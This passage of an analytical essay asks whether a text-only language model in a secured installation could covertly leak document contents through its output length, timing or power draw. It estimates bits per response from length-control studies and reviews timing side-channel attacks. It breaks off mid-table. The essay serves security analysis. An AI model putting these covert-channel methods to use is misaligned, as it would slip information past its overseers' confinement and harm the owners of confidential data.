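# Can a language model signal through its own inference workload? Output length, response time, computation and power draw

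## Covert channels and how a language model computes an answer

A covert channel is a path not built for communication that a sender deliberately uses to pass information. Security researchers have studied such channels since the 1970s, mostly between programs that share a computer. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, raise a narrower version of the problem. Some can only write text, but writing takes time and electricity, and someone outside the system may be able to measure both.

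Suppose a defence ministry runs such a model on servers in a guarded building. Documents arrive through a one-way link, a device that lets data in but physically cannot carry it out. Analysts in the room ask questions about the documents and read the answers on a screen. The model cannot execute code or call tools. This is not quite an air gap, which would mean no network connection at all, but nothing the model writes can travel back through the link.

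The text therefore stays in the room unless an analyst carries it out. But the servers draw power through a cable that passes through the wall, and they turn nearly all of it into heat, which the cooling system carries out of the room. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), surveys the ways information can leave an AI server room. It covers radio waves and light, sound in air and in solid structures, sound and voltage in the cooling water, signals on power lines, and people who walk in and out with a flash drive. The adversary in that survey is a state that owns the building and may hide transmitters inside the servers. The ministry's model has no transmitter, but it does affect how much work the servers do and for how long. The question is whether it could vary that work on purpose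 so that somebody outside the room learns something about the documents.

### Lampson's confinement problem

The general form of the question comes from Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer gives confidential data to a service, a program owned by someone else, and wants to be sure that the service will not pass the data to its owner. Access controls do not help, because the service has to read the data to do its job. The customer may also never discover a leak, because a leak generally leaves no sign, unlike a malfunction, which leaves wrong results as evidence.

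One of Lampson's examples is the bill for using a service. The service's owner has to receive a copy, so if the service calculates the amount, it can use that amount to encode information about the customer's data. A strict format for bills limits the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. To eliminate it, the customer must compute the bill from published prices, and the owner may accept or reject the result. Lampson pointed out that industrial purchase orders already work this way.

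A service can also send information without using a document, by varying how much it computes relative to how much it reads and writes. A second program on the same machine can detect the system speeding up or slowing down. This channel is noisy, but Lampson argued that information theory provides a way to send a message through it reliably as long as the effect is not zero, although the rate may be very low.

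In Lampson's classification, the bill is a "legitimate" channel, since it has to reach the owner anyway, and the effect on system load is a covert one, among "those not intended for information transfer at all". Later usage is looser. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, applies the roles of customer, service and owner to AI agents and discusses information in the exact amount of the bill as a covert channel too. The length of a language model's answer fits both of Lampson's categories. It is a property of the text, which has a legitimate recipient, and many commercial services charge by the amount of text, so it would appear on the bill directly. It also determines how long the hardware works, which the building's electricity supply can reveal although it was not set up to do so. In the ministry, only the electricity supply carries this information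 outside.

The remedies in the 1973 paper also apply to language models. Lampson's principle of masking requires the caller, not the confined program, to determine what goes into every legitimate and covert channel. The operating system must then enforce the caller's specification, for instance by slowing the program down or generating disk accesses the program does not need. This may be very inefficient, so a customer who can tolerate some leakage may prefer to limit the channel's capacity, the highest rate at which it can reliably carry information.

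Much of the research that bears on language models concerns side channels, which differ from covert channels only in being unintentional. A side channel is a physical or timing by-product of computation from which an observer can learn something. The two kinds of channel can be physically identical, and *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) demonstrates both on a single path. Programs that use different graphics processors in one server compete for the same main memory, so one program can detect another's activity by timing its own memory reads. In the covert version, a cooperating program deliberately puts load on the memory. In the side-channel version, the load comes from a language model server answering a request, and the attacker uses the duration of the disturbance to estimate how much text the model produced or whether it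 refused to answer.

The second experiment differs substantially from the first because its cooperating sender was a program written for the purpose, and a model without code execution cannot start such a program. The experiment with the unwitting server shows that the length of an answer leaks, but it does not show whether a model could use the leak.

Messages hidden in the wording of an answer are a separate subject. Gaure, Koffas and colleagues (2024) showed in *L² · M = C² Large Language Models Are Covert Channels* that text from an open model can carry such messages. An observer needs the text to read them, and the observer outside the ministry never sees it.

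### How a server turns a prompt into text

A server program sits between the analyst and the model and determines most of what happens to a request. The account below mostly follows Gordic's *Inside vLLM*, which explains how vLLM, an open-source server, works.

The analyst's question and the documents that go with it form the prompt. The server splits the prompt into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and puts the request in a queue. A scheduler selects the requests for the next round of computation by order of arrival or by priority. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) describes two earlier stages that larger installations add. Admission control accepts or rejects each request, and a router picks the machine that will handle it.

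Computation begins with prefill, in which the accelerator (a chip built for neural network arithmetic, usually a GPU) processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel. For each token, it computes sets of numbers that later steps will need, and the server keeps them in memory as the key-value cache. Prefill involves so much arithmetic that the speed of the chip's computing units limits how fast it runs.

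Then comes decode, which produces the answer one token at a time. Each step runs the newest token through the model and reads back the stored context of everything before it. The result is a score for every token in the model's vocabulary; Llama 2, the model that Gaure and colleagues used, has 32,000 of them. The server converts the scores ℓ into probabilities q by the formula

qᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/T)

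where T, the temperature, is a setting that the operator or user picks. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens. The server usually discards the least likely candidates, draws one token from the rest, adds it to the text and feeds it back in as the input for the next step. The draw is often less random than it sounds. At about 40 percent of positions in the runs of Gaure and colleagues, the cutoff left only one candidate.

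A decode step does little arithmetic for a single request, but it must fetch the stored context and the model's weights, the fixed numbers that training produced, so memory traffic limits its speed. Fetching the weights takes the same memory traffic for one request as for many, so servers process several requests together, which is called batching. In continuous batching, a request can join or leave the group after any step. If the memory for stored context fills up, the server may suspend a request and recompute its context later.

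Decode stops when the server draws a special end token, when the answer reaches a length limit, or when the text matches a stop string specified in advance. An operator can also set the server to ignore the end token, as engineers do in benchmarks that need outputs of a fixed length.

Ramani and Tantawi (2026), in *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling*, put numbers on these phases. Take a prompt of n tokens and an answer of m tokens. Let β be the computing time per token and γ the time to read or write the stored context of one token. Step k of the decode phase then costs β + γ(n + k), because the step has to handle the prompt and everything written so far. Adding up all m steps gives the decode work for the whole answer:

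βm + γm(n + (m + 1)/2)

With a 1,000-token prompt, the work is 100β + 105,050γ for a 100-token answer and 200β + 220,100γ for a 200-token answer. Doubling the answer's length slightly more than doubles the work, so length has a fairly regular physical effect.

The time an observer could measure is less regular because it depends on other people's requests. In the same model, a step that serves X requests at once takes α + Xδ, where α is a fixed overhead and δ is the average work that each request adds. Ramani and Tantawi tested their predictions on an Nvidia H100 accelerator at light to moderate load. The error in the average time between tokens was about 5 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 8 percent for Qwen2.5-14B. The formula was built to help operators decide how many servers to run, and it treats every request as an average request. The test therefore doesn't show how well anyone could infer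 one answer's length from the timing of a busy machine.

### What the model can and cannot influence

At each step, a language model outputs only a list of scores for the possible next tokens, and the server uses those scores to draw one. The model "chooses" a long answer in the sense that its weights and the context make the tokens of a long answer likely and the end token unlikely until late. For the length to work as a covert channel, it would also have to depend on the information being sent, not just on how much there is to say.

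The table below sets out who or what controls each feature of the workload when the model can only write.

| Feature of the workload | What sets it | Influence of the model's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a request | The user and the server's queue | None |
| Length of the prompt | The user and the documents | None in a first request; earlier answers lengthen later prompts in a conversation |
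| Number of decode steps | The end token, stop strings and the length limit | Direct, up to the limit |
| Work in each step | The model's design and the stored context | Grows as the text grows |
| Other requests in the batch | The scheduler | Slight: a long answer holds its place for longer |
| Clock speed of the accelerator | Firmware, driver and operator | Indirect at most, through the load |
| Pauses between steps | The server | No direct control |

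The biggest difference between a language model and a malicious program is that the model cannot choose to idle. Software that signals through power lines, which MIRI mentions in its survey, can switch between heavy and light work whenever its author chooses. While a language model's request is active, the server runs one step after another at its own pace. After the end token, the model computes nothing until someone sends a new request. The model also has no clock. It can influence the number of steps, but the server and hardware determine how long those steps take and how much power they draw.

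Two features give some current models somewhat more influence over their workload. Many models generate reasoning tokens, hidden from the recipient, before they answer, so the amount of computation can change while the visible text stays the same length. Some use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the model's subnetworks, so the choice of token can affect which parts of the hardware are busy.

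### Hardware signalling in the literature on AI confinement

Writers on AI safety took up the confinement problem well before today's language models existed. Roman Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the singularity* (*Journal of Consciousness Studies*, 2012) restated it for a superintelligent system and proposed a protocol for a more secure enclosure. Concerns about hardware recur in this literature. The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) lists under "system resource attacks" the possibility that a physically isolated AI might still manipulate components of its machine to open a covert channel.

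The passage closest to the ministry's case is a single clause in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, where Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) suggested that an AI might reach its researchers or distant third parties "by adjusting its computation to shape its power-usage graphs". They offered it as one example among others that nobody had thought of yet, in a discussion of how people might release an AI by accident. They did not estimate how much information could get through or how far away a reader could be. The system they had in mind was also much more capable, possibly able to find new security flaws and hack its way out, so "adjusting its computation" could have meant running arbitrary code.

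Other papers describe physical barriers. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) gives a metal box that shields an AI's radio emissions as an example of confinement. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) puts the human operator in a glass box, surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage, a conducting enclosure that blocks radio waves. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. Boxes like these address radio waves and human tampering, but a computer inside one still needs a source of electricity.

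Detailed engineering work on AI confinement came late. *Guillotine* (2025), a proposal for isolating malicious AI systems, claims to be the first paper, to its authors' knowledge, to work out confinement at the level of real computer systems.

The best-known illustration of hardware signalling is probably an AI speeding up and slowing down a cooling fan to send something like Morse code. To set the fan's speed, the AI would need control of the operating system or the firmware beneath it, which a model that only writes text doesn't have. A fan that adjusts automatically to temperature will respond to the model's workload, but then the signal is in the workload, and the fan is only a slow and poor way to measure it.

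### Five premises

The ministry's model can get information out through its workload only if five things are all true. Each needs its own evidence, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for another.

1. The workload varies with what the model generates. For the number of tokens this follows from how decode works, and the formulas of Ramani and Tantawi describe the size of the effect. Other kinds of variation, such as differences in the work per token, need measurements on real hardware.

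2. The model can choose the variation. Evidence here has to come from experiments on the behaviour of models, for instance on how closely a model can hit a given length while still answering the question it received. Side-channel attacks cannot supply it, however well they work, because the systems they observe are not trying to send anything.

3. The variation reaches an observer above the noise. This depends heavily on where the observer sits. A program on the same server gets a much cleaner view than a meter on the building's supply, which adds together every request on every machine along with the lights and the air conditioning. Success at the first position does not carry over to the second.

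4. The observer can interpret the variation. The attack in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* needed calibration on one process before it could estimate lengths on another. Even a perfect estimate of length means nothing to an observer who does not know what the length stands for, so the two sides need some shared convention. The ministry cannot rule one out just because its link runs one way: documents come in through that link, and an outsider may have written some of them.

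5. The bits that pass matter. A channel far too slow to copy an archive could still answer a yes-or-no question, and Schroeder de Witt argues that a strategic sender would spend even a single bit on the most damaging fact available. How much harm follows therefore depends on what the documents contain and on what the observer already knows, as well as on the rate.

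## How precisely a model can set the length of its output

A language model controls the length of its output more directly than any other part of its workload, but to signal with length, it would have to stop near a length it had chosen beforehand. Several research groups have measured how closely models match a given length, mostly because people want summaries and articles of a fixed size and models are bad at producing them.

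A model may control the length of its output exactly, approximately or not at all. With exact control, it ends every answer at the intended token. With approximate control, its answers scatter around the intended length, but an observer can still distinguish two intended lengths if they are far enough apart. Without control, length can still correlate with something, such as the difficulty of the question.

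A model can send a message of its choosing only if it can control the length of its output exactly or approximately, because a sender has to be free to pick the signal. If hard questions get long answers, someone who sees a long answer learns that the question was probably hard. But the model couldn't use this side channel to pass on a name from one of the documents, since the name doesn't make the question any harder.

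### Small models aiming at a token count

In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models to summarise US government reports in a given number of tokens, from 100 to 400 in steps of 50. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, missed its target by 52 tokens on average and came within 10 tokens in 15 percent of its summaries.

The researchers then had a program interrupt the model after each sentence and insert the number of tokens used so far. In a further version, the prompt also contained one worked example. The table gives the mean error in tokens.

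| Model | Target in the prompt only | With a running count | With a running count and an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58 | 61 | 26 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52 | 23 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 109 | 34 | 26 |

With the running count, Qwen3-8B came within 10 tokens of the target in 58 percent of its summaries. The count did not help Qwen3-4B on average until the model also had an example to follow.

The models' main weakness seems to be keeping track of how much they have written. Xiao and colleagues collected 1,000 summaries, fed each one back to the model that wrote it and asked how many tokens it contained. The counting errors grew with the length of the text, as did the errors in hitting a target length. Nothing in the ministry's server supplies a running count, so the first column is the best guide to what these models could do there.

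Precision also depends on the unit used for the target. Llama-3.1-8B missed by 109 tokens when the target was in tokens, but by only 33 words when it was in words.

### Counting in the text and in hidden reasoning

Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, used a prompt that makes the model count down as it writes. The model puts a number in angle brackets before every word, starting at the target length and going down by one each time, so it only has to continue a visible sequence. When GPT-4.1 wrote passages of 1 to 1,000 words, the countdown raised the share with exactly the right length from 2 to 94 percent and cut the mean error from 129 words to 2.

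Results on other tasks were less consistent. In their abstract, Xie and Lee report that exact compliance rose from below 30 to above 95 percent on MT-Bench-LI, a set of varied instructions with length targets, but their results table for that test shows a rise from 9.7 to 74.9 percent. The full results for one-sentence news summaries are closer to the abstract's figures, at 30 and 96 percent. The countdown also made GPT-4.1's answers on MT-Bench-LI worse, with another model's rating of them falling from 4.8 to 4.1 out of 10.

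An analyst would immediately notice a number before every word. The server also has to generate these numbers, which Xie and Lee removed before measuring length, so the hardware runs many more decode steps than the word count suggests.

A reasoning model could count words in its hidden reasoning, where an analyst would not see it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a draft in its reasoning, counted the words and revised the draft if the count was wrong. This partly helped with short targets and failed with long ones. Xie and Lee report that OpenAI's o4-mini, another reasoning model, did better than GPT-4.1 in the 1-to-1,000-word test when neither had the countdown. It hit the exact length 42 percent of the time, with a mean error of 34 words.

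These figures leave out hidden reasoning, which also takes up decode steps. A model might write exactly 200 visible words after a highly variable amount of reasoning, which would blur the signal. It isn't clear that models can control the length of their reasoning nearly as well as the length of their visible output. In a side experiment in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026), two versions of Qwen3-4B solved 500 school maths problems after being told not to reason. The ordinary version wrote 24 tokens on average and the reasoning version wrote 575.

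### Larger and newer models

LIFEBench tested 26 models on 10,800 requests, with targets from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese). Its basic measure is the deviation

(actual length − target length) / target length

and the reported figure is the average size of this deviation, ignoring its sign. OpenAI's o3-mini did best at 13 percent, and most models were off by 20 to 40 percent. No model did consistently well at 4,096 words or more. Even with the countdown prompt, Xie and Lee got GPT-4.1 to hit LIFEBench's targets exactly only 39 percent of the time.

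These results suggest that length control would be difficult in the ministry's work. It got markedly worse in 21 of the 26 models as the input grew longer, and 19 of them scored lowest on summaries of long documents. Models also reported the wrong length for their own text. When asked to add a word count to its answer, GLM-4-9B-Chat gave the number in the request even when the text had a different length.

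An observer of the hardware sees decode steps, so token counts are more relevant than word counts. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) converted LIFEBench to tokens, with targets from 32 to 1,024. Among the leading models of early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 missed exact targets by 66 percent on average, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 91 percent and GPT-5.4 by 135 percent. An average above 100 percent must include overshoots, since an answer can't fall short by more than its whole target. Large percentage overshoots are easy when the target is short. For example, a 75-token answer to a request for 32 tokens misses by 134 percent. Some of the excess may also be hidden reasoning, because the researchers took some lengths from providers' token counts, which may include it.

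In the same study, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, missed the target length by 71 percent when given only the target, and by 141 percent with a countdown prompt adapted to tokens. Eight rounds of writing and revision, with a second model guiding the choice of each token, reduced the error to 6 percent. The ministry's model would have neither the second model nor the rounds of revision.

I would be wrong to read the poor token results as proof that the channel is closed.

 

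A model can vary its token count by writing more or fewer words, without planning in tokens. A consistent error in length doesn't degrade the signal. If a model always wrote twice its target length, an observer who knew this could halve the output length to recover the target. But variation in output length for the same target does limit the channel.

Some recent models are fairly consistent in the length of their output. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, asks models to write briefs of at most 3,000 words. GPT-6 Astra wrote 50 briefs under this cap, all between 2,146 and 2,504 words long. Without the cap, its briefs ran from 5,794 to 8,728 words. Claude Opus 5's briefs ranged from 2,846 to 7,069 words, and 27 of 30 reached or exceeded the cap. A cap is a looser demand than an exact target, and these figures don't show whether GPT-6 Astra could have kept to a different length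 just as consistently.

### From precision to bits

If an observer can reliably distinguish N lengths, one response carries at most log₂ N bits. Two lengths give one bit, enough to answer one yes-or-no question, and each further bit requires twice as many lengths.

Without the running count, Qwen3-8B had a range of 300 tokens and a mean error of 52. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the target, the standard deviation is 52 × √(π/2), or about 65 tokens. With only two intended lengths, 100 and 400, the dividing line at 250 is 2.3 standard deviations from each, and the observer misreads about one answer in 100. After allowing for those mistakes, a response carries 0.92 bits. Adding a third length at 250 reduces this slightly, to 0.87 bits, because the dividing lines are then only 75 tokens from the targets and the observer misreads about one answer in six. So this model can send about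 one bit per response.

With the running count and an example, the mean error was 17 tokens. By the same calculation, the model could use four lengths, or roughly two bits, with about the same risk of confusing neighbouring lengths. Tripling the model's precision therefore adds only about one bit. Exact control over 1,000 lengths would give log₂ 1,000, or about ten bits. GPT-4.1 with the countdown comes close to that, but only when length is measured in words and the numbers are visible.

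These estimates assume the observer counts the tokens perfectly and knows which lengths the model might intend. Someone outside the building would have to infer the count from elapsed time or power, which adds error. The estimates also assume the question allows any length in the range, the operator doesn't pad or fix the output, and errors are equally large at every length. Xiao and colleagues found that errors grow with length, so the bell curve is only a rough approximation.

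### When the observer does not know the question

Most questions call for an answer of a certain length. An analyst who asks for a date expects a line and would wonder why the model wrote four pages. LIFEBench largely avoids this constraint, because Zhang and colleagues chose tasks that allow answers of many lengths and left out yes-or-no questions. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how much a model could vary the length of its answers in everyday work without seeming odd.

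Natural length also varies between tasks. In *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026), responses to problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, were on average more than three times as long as responses to the simpler exercises in MBPP. Someone who doesn't know the question can't tell whether the model deliberately lengthened its answer or the question needed a long one.

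Two experiments indicate the size of this handicap. *TailSieve* (2026) analyses 64 prompts, with eight responses to each from every tested training stage of Qwen3.5-2B. Differences between prompts accounted for 65 percent of the variation in length and random sampling for 26 percent. By these figures, the standard deviation of length is nearly twice as large for an observer who doesn't know the prompt as for one who does. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar ratio for Llama-3.1-8B on school maths problems. Repeated answers to one problem differed from their median length by 30 to 35 tokens on average, while answers across all problems differed from the overall median by 59.

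When there are many distinguishable lengths, doubling the scatter reduces the information per response by about one bit. With two lengths, the loss is proportionally larger. In the example above, the observer would misread one answer in eight, and the information per response would fall to about half a bit.

However, the penalty applies only if the model makes answers longer or shorter than they would otherwise have been. It does not apply to a model that can hit a chosen number of tokens whatever the question. Qwen3-8B's 52-token error is already an average over many different reports, so it includes any effect of the report on length. For a model like that, the question matters mainly because it limits which lengths look normal.

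The observer may also know roughly what the questions are. If the ministry uses its model for one routine job, such as a daily summary, natural lengths will vary less. A fixed system prompt, an instruction the operator places before every request, can have a similar effect. *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) ran 500 prompts eight times with such an instruction and eight times without, and found that the instruction often reduced the variation in length between runs of the same prompt.

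### Instructed and uninstructed control

In the experiments on hitting a target length, the researchers put the number in the prompt, where the model could refer back to it at every step. A model signaling covertly would have to choose the length itself based on the documents, keep to it without writing it down, and still answer the analyst's question properly. It may therefore be less precise than a model following an instruction. The experiments also did not test whether a model would try to signal this way.

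Training can improve control considerably, so models can become more precise than the error rates of untrained models suggest. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, rewarded four small models for hitting word targets and also trained them to count the words in their own output. The models' scores on three tests of length control rose by about 21 points on average, while their scores for general ability fell by 1.5 points.

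There is also some evidence that models track length without being told to. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in text with a fixed line width. It identifies internal features for the position in the current line, the width of the previous line and the distance from the limit. The model tracks these numbers without writing them down. But a line is much shorter than an answer, and the model takes the limit from the surrounding text rather than choosing it.

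Merzouk and colleagues could roughly predict the length of a whole answer from a model's internal state before it had written a single token. In Llama-3.1-8B, the mean error was 42 tokens, against 59 for always guessing the median. By shifting the internal state along the direction their predictor used, they moved the average answer length from 227 tokens to anywhere between 155 and 283. A model's internal state can therefore affect the length of its answer without any mention of length in the text. However, the researchers made this shift themselves and did not establish that the model controls length the same way on its own. None of these studies had a model answer a question while using the length of its answer to represent something unrelated that it had read.

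## How response time depends on what the model writes

An observer outside the building cannot count tokens, but may be able to tell how long the server works on an answer. The time a user waits for a complete answer is roughly

response time = queueing + prefill + (number of tokens × time per token)

where queueing is the wait before the server starts on the request. Anyone who measures across a network also has to allow for the network's own delay. Suppose queueing and prefill take half a second each and the server produces a token every 20 milliseconds. A 100-token answer then takes 3 seconds and a 400-token answer takes 9.

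The number of tokens is the only term the model controls directly. Queueing depends on how many other people are using the server, and prefill depends on the length of the prompt and the speed of the hardware. The time per token also depends mainly on the server, although some servers produce predictable text faster. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives an example in which the same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre GPU, 8 seconds through a commercial provider and 20 seconds on a consumer GPU.

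Timing weakens the one-bit signal that Qwen3-8B could send by aiming at 100 or 400 tokens. Its scatter of about 65 tokens becomes 1.3 seconds, and the dividing line, at 6 seconds, is 3 seconds from each target. If nothing else varies, the observer still misreads about one answer in 100. If queueing and prefill also fluctuate, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, the observer misreads one in ten, and the information per answer falls from 0.92 to about 0.5 bits. At 5 seconds it falls to about 0.14 bits. (Like the earlier estimates, these assume bell curves.)

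### Waiting and hidden reasoning

A model without tools can pass time only by generating tokens, but a model with tools can run a command that waits. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked AI agents that can run commands to work on tasks for a stated length of time. In 14 of the 158 GPT-6 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish early and then ran a sleep command. The ministry's model has no such command, and asking for a delay in words is a poor substitute. *SkillWatermark* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested instructions to wait some seconds or to think carefully before answering, and these produced extra reasoning tokens but no clean delay.

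Hidden reasoning is therefore the closest a model can come to pausing. At 20 milliseconds per token, a response with 100 visible tokens takes 4 seconds if the model first writes 50 reasoning tokens, and 43 seconds if it writes 2,000. The analyst sees the same answer either way, so the answer's length would not look odd.

But the sender would have to control the length of its reasoning, and the evidence so far suggests that models don't do this well. In one of the *AgentTime* runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was supposed to spend 75 seconds on a hard question. It reasoned for ten minutes before it first checked the clock, and answered after 15 minutes. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko note that larger models have more control over their reasoning than smaller ones, and expect models to get better at controlling how long they take, too.

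### Whether models can judge elapsed time

A model cannot determine from the text how fast the server is running. Garikaparthi asked four models to estimate how long they would take on each of 68 tasks, then timed them. GPT-5's median estimate was six times the actual time, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. The estimates of two small open models were not clearly related to the actual times. Estimating the time after a task was no easier, and GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8 seconds.

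Newer agents do much better when they can read a clock. Across the 222 tasks in *AgentTime*, GPT-6 Astra typically missed the requested duration by a factor of 1.2, and Fable 5.1 by a factor of 2.9. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked agents how long 23 finished tasks had taken, first with the full record of the session and then with timestamps and other clues removed. Without the clues, the typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.4 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and to about 2.6 for Astra and Fable 5.1. The researchers concluded that agents cannot control how much clock time their answers take.

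Models seem to associate longer text with longer generation time. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) showed six open models 300 pairs of responses and told them that one model had produced both responses in each pair at a constant speed. The models identified the slower response 67 to 92 percent of the time, and 93 to 100 percent when they also had the token counts. They also wrote shorter answers when a user claimed to be in a hurry.

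This cruder knowledge may be enough for signalling. The model does not need to know whether 400 tokens take 8 seconds or 40, as long as the observer can find out the server's speed. The lack of a clock matters more when the speed keeps changing, because the model cannot adjust its answer to make up for a busy server.

### Speculative decoding

Many servers speed up text generation with speculative decoding, which makes the time per token depend on the text. A small, fast draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model then checks them all in a single step. This saves time because the large model can check several tokens at once much faster than it can write them one by one. The server keeps the proposed tokens that come before the first rejected one, adds one token from the large model, and starts again.

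Jones, Yuan and Maffeis (2026), in *Speedbumps*, set out the arithmetic. In the standard version with random sampling, if the small model gives a proposed token probability q and the large model gives it probability p, the server accepts it with probability

min(1, p/q)

and otherwise draws a replacement in a way that leaves the large model's output probabilities unchanged. A token counts only if the server has accepted all the ones before it. Suppose the small model drafts five tokens and each has the same chance a of acceptance. The average number of tokens per round is then

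1 + a + a² + a³ + a⁴ + a⁵

which is 4.7 for highly predictable text with a = 0.9, and 2.0 for text with a = 0.5. If every round takes equally long, the predictable text comes out more than twice as fast.

Differences between real tasks are smaller. Jones and colleagues ran Vicuna-13B, an open model, on one request at a time. Without random sampling, a separate draft model made Vicuna 1.54 times as fast on school maths problems, 1.57 times on news summaries and 2.10 times on programming exercises. With random sampling at temperature 1, these speedups fell to 1.28, 1.32 and 1.38 times. EAGLE-3, the fastest of the seven methods they tested, drafts from the large model's internal features. It made Vicuna 3.4 to 3.6 times as fast on all three tasks without random sampling.

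This mostly makes it harder for an observer who sees only total time to estimate the output's length. At the first set of speeds, a 400-token program takes as long as a maths solution of about 290 tokens.

A model might also change its speed on purpose by writing text that is easier or harder to predict, but it would have to do this without knowing which drafts the server had accepted. Jones and colleagues did not test whether a model could do this.

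### The timing attacks of 2024

Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, showed that such differences can be measured over the internet. They sent GPT-4 easy requests, such as counting from 1 to 100, and harder ones, such as writing a program to test for prime numbers, and timed the first 100 tokens. The June 2023 version was equally fast on both. A later preview of GPT-4 Turbo was 10 percent faster on the easy requests than on the harder ones, and the April 2024 release was twice as fast. They could not tell which technique OpenAI was using.

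They then tried to identify what users were discussing from encrypted traffic. With open models and five methods of fast inference, they could distinguish requests for medical advice from requests for coding help with 89.5 to 99.8 percent accuracy after several exchanges. On the ChatGPT website, they used packet sizes as well as timing and reached about 80 percent accuracy from a single message. They also tried to identify which of ten languages a story was written in, and were right almost half the time. For this test they used only the first 400 packets, so that the story's length could not reveal the language.

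The patterns did not always last. Attacks trained on one day still worked on Claude models a month later. On GPT-4 they gradually got worse, and on GPT-3.5 they suddenly became no better than guessing, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model.

Carlini and Nasr proposed sending tokens at a fixed rate. Sending one every 80 milliseconds added less than 10 percent to the traffic and delayed each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds. A fixed rate hides the timing of the tokens in an answer, but it hides the answer's length only if the provider keeps sending after the answer ends. It also leaves the accelerator's work unchanged, so it would not prevent signalling through the ministry's power cable.

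In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) used total response time instead, which works even if the provider sends the whole answer at once. On their own machine, which handled one request at a time, the correlation between time and token count was at least 0.987 for four open models. For GPT-4o, accessed through OpenAI's service, it was 0.370, so token count accounted for only about 14 percent of the variation in time.

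Even so, total time was informative when the researchers knew what the user was doing. Models need more tokens for the same content in some languages than in others, so the researchers could use the timing of 50 translations to identify the target language, with an average precision of 76 to 83 percent. When a model had to sort texts into two classes and explain its choice, it often wrote longer explanations for one class. From timing, the researchers could identify GPT-4o's choice in 75 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

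In the part of the classification experiment that comes closest to controlled signalling, Zhang and colleagues varied the length of the explanations in the prompt's worked examples. When the examples exaggerated the model's existing tendency to write longer answers for some classes, success at guessing the class rose by about 15 percent on average. When the examples opposed that tendency, it sometimes reversed and sometimes only weakened. So text in the prompt can link a model's conclusion to the length of its answer. But the researchers chose that link, and it concerned the question the model was answering.

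With token counts available, an instruction to write 60 words cut the success rate on GPT-4o from 88 to 62 percent but left it at about 80 percent on Gemma2-9B.

### Whisper Leak

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) is the broadest test of this kind, covering 28 models from major providers. Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. Encryption hides the words, but an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a constant. Someone on the same network can therefore see the size of each piece and when it arrives.

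McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether this was enough to spot a sensitive topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to every model. For comparison, they used 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They added random extra spaces to the prompts to keep providers from reusing stored results. They trained three kinds of classifier on the traffic, holding back 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

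McDonald and Bar Or measure success by combining precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, with recall, the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100 percent and random guessing scores about 50. They write that 17 of the 28 models scored above 98 percent, but their results table shows 13 at 98 percent or higher and 17 above 97. The lowest score was 71 percent, for Amazon's Nova Lite.

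Most of the attack's accuracy came from packet sizes. On a typical model, it scored about 97 percent using sizes alone and about 71 percent using timing alone, but for Google's Gemini models timing was generally at least as informative as size. Raising the temperature, which makes answers more varied, had no statistically significant effect on the attack against GPT-4o on Microsoft's servers, the only model on which this was tested. Training the attack on more data made it more accurate against that model.

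They also estimated that, for 17 models, if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic, an eavesdropper could catch a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms. In its account of the work, Microsoft describes these figures as projections limited by the amount and variety of the data. The limit is serious because even a classifier that made no mistakes on all 11,716 unrelated questions could have an actual false-alarm rate of around one in 3,900. At that rate, 10,000 unrelated conversations would set off two or three false alarms, while the eavesdropper would have only a one-in-five chance of catching the real one.

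McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences. The table gives their results for GPT-4o-mini, which was both easy to attack and hard to protect.

| Defence | Where GPT-4o-mini ran | Score without | Score with |
|---|---|---|---|
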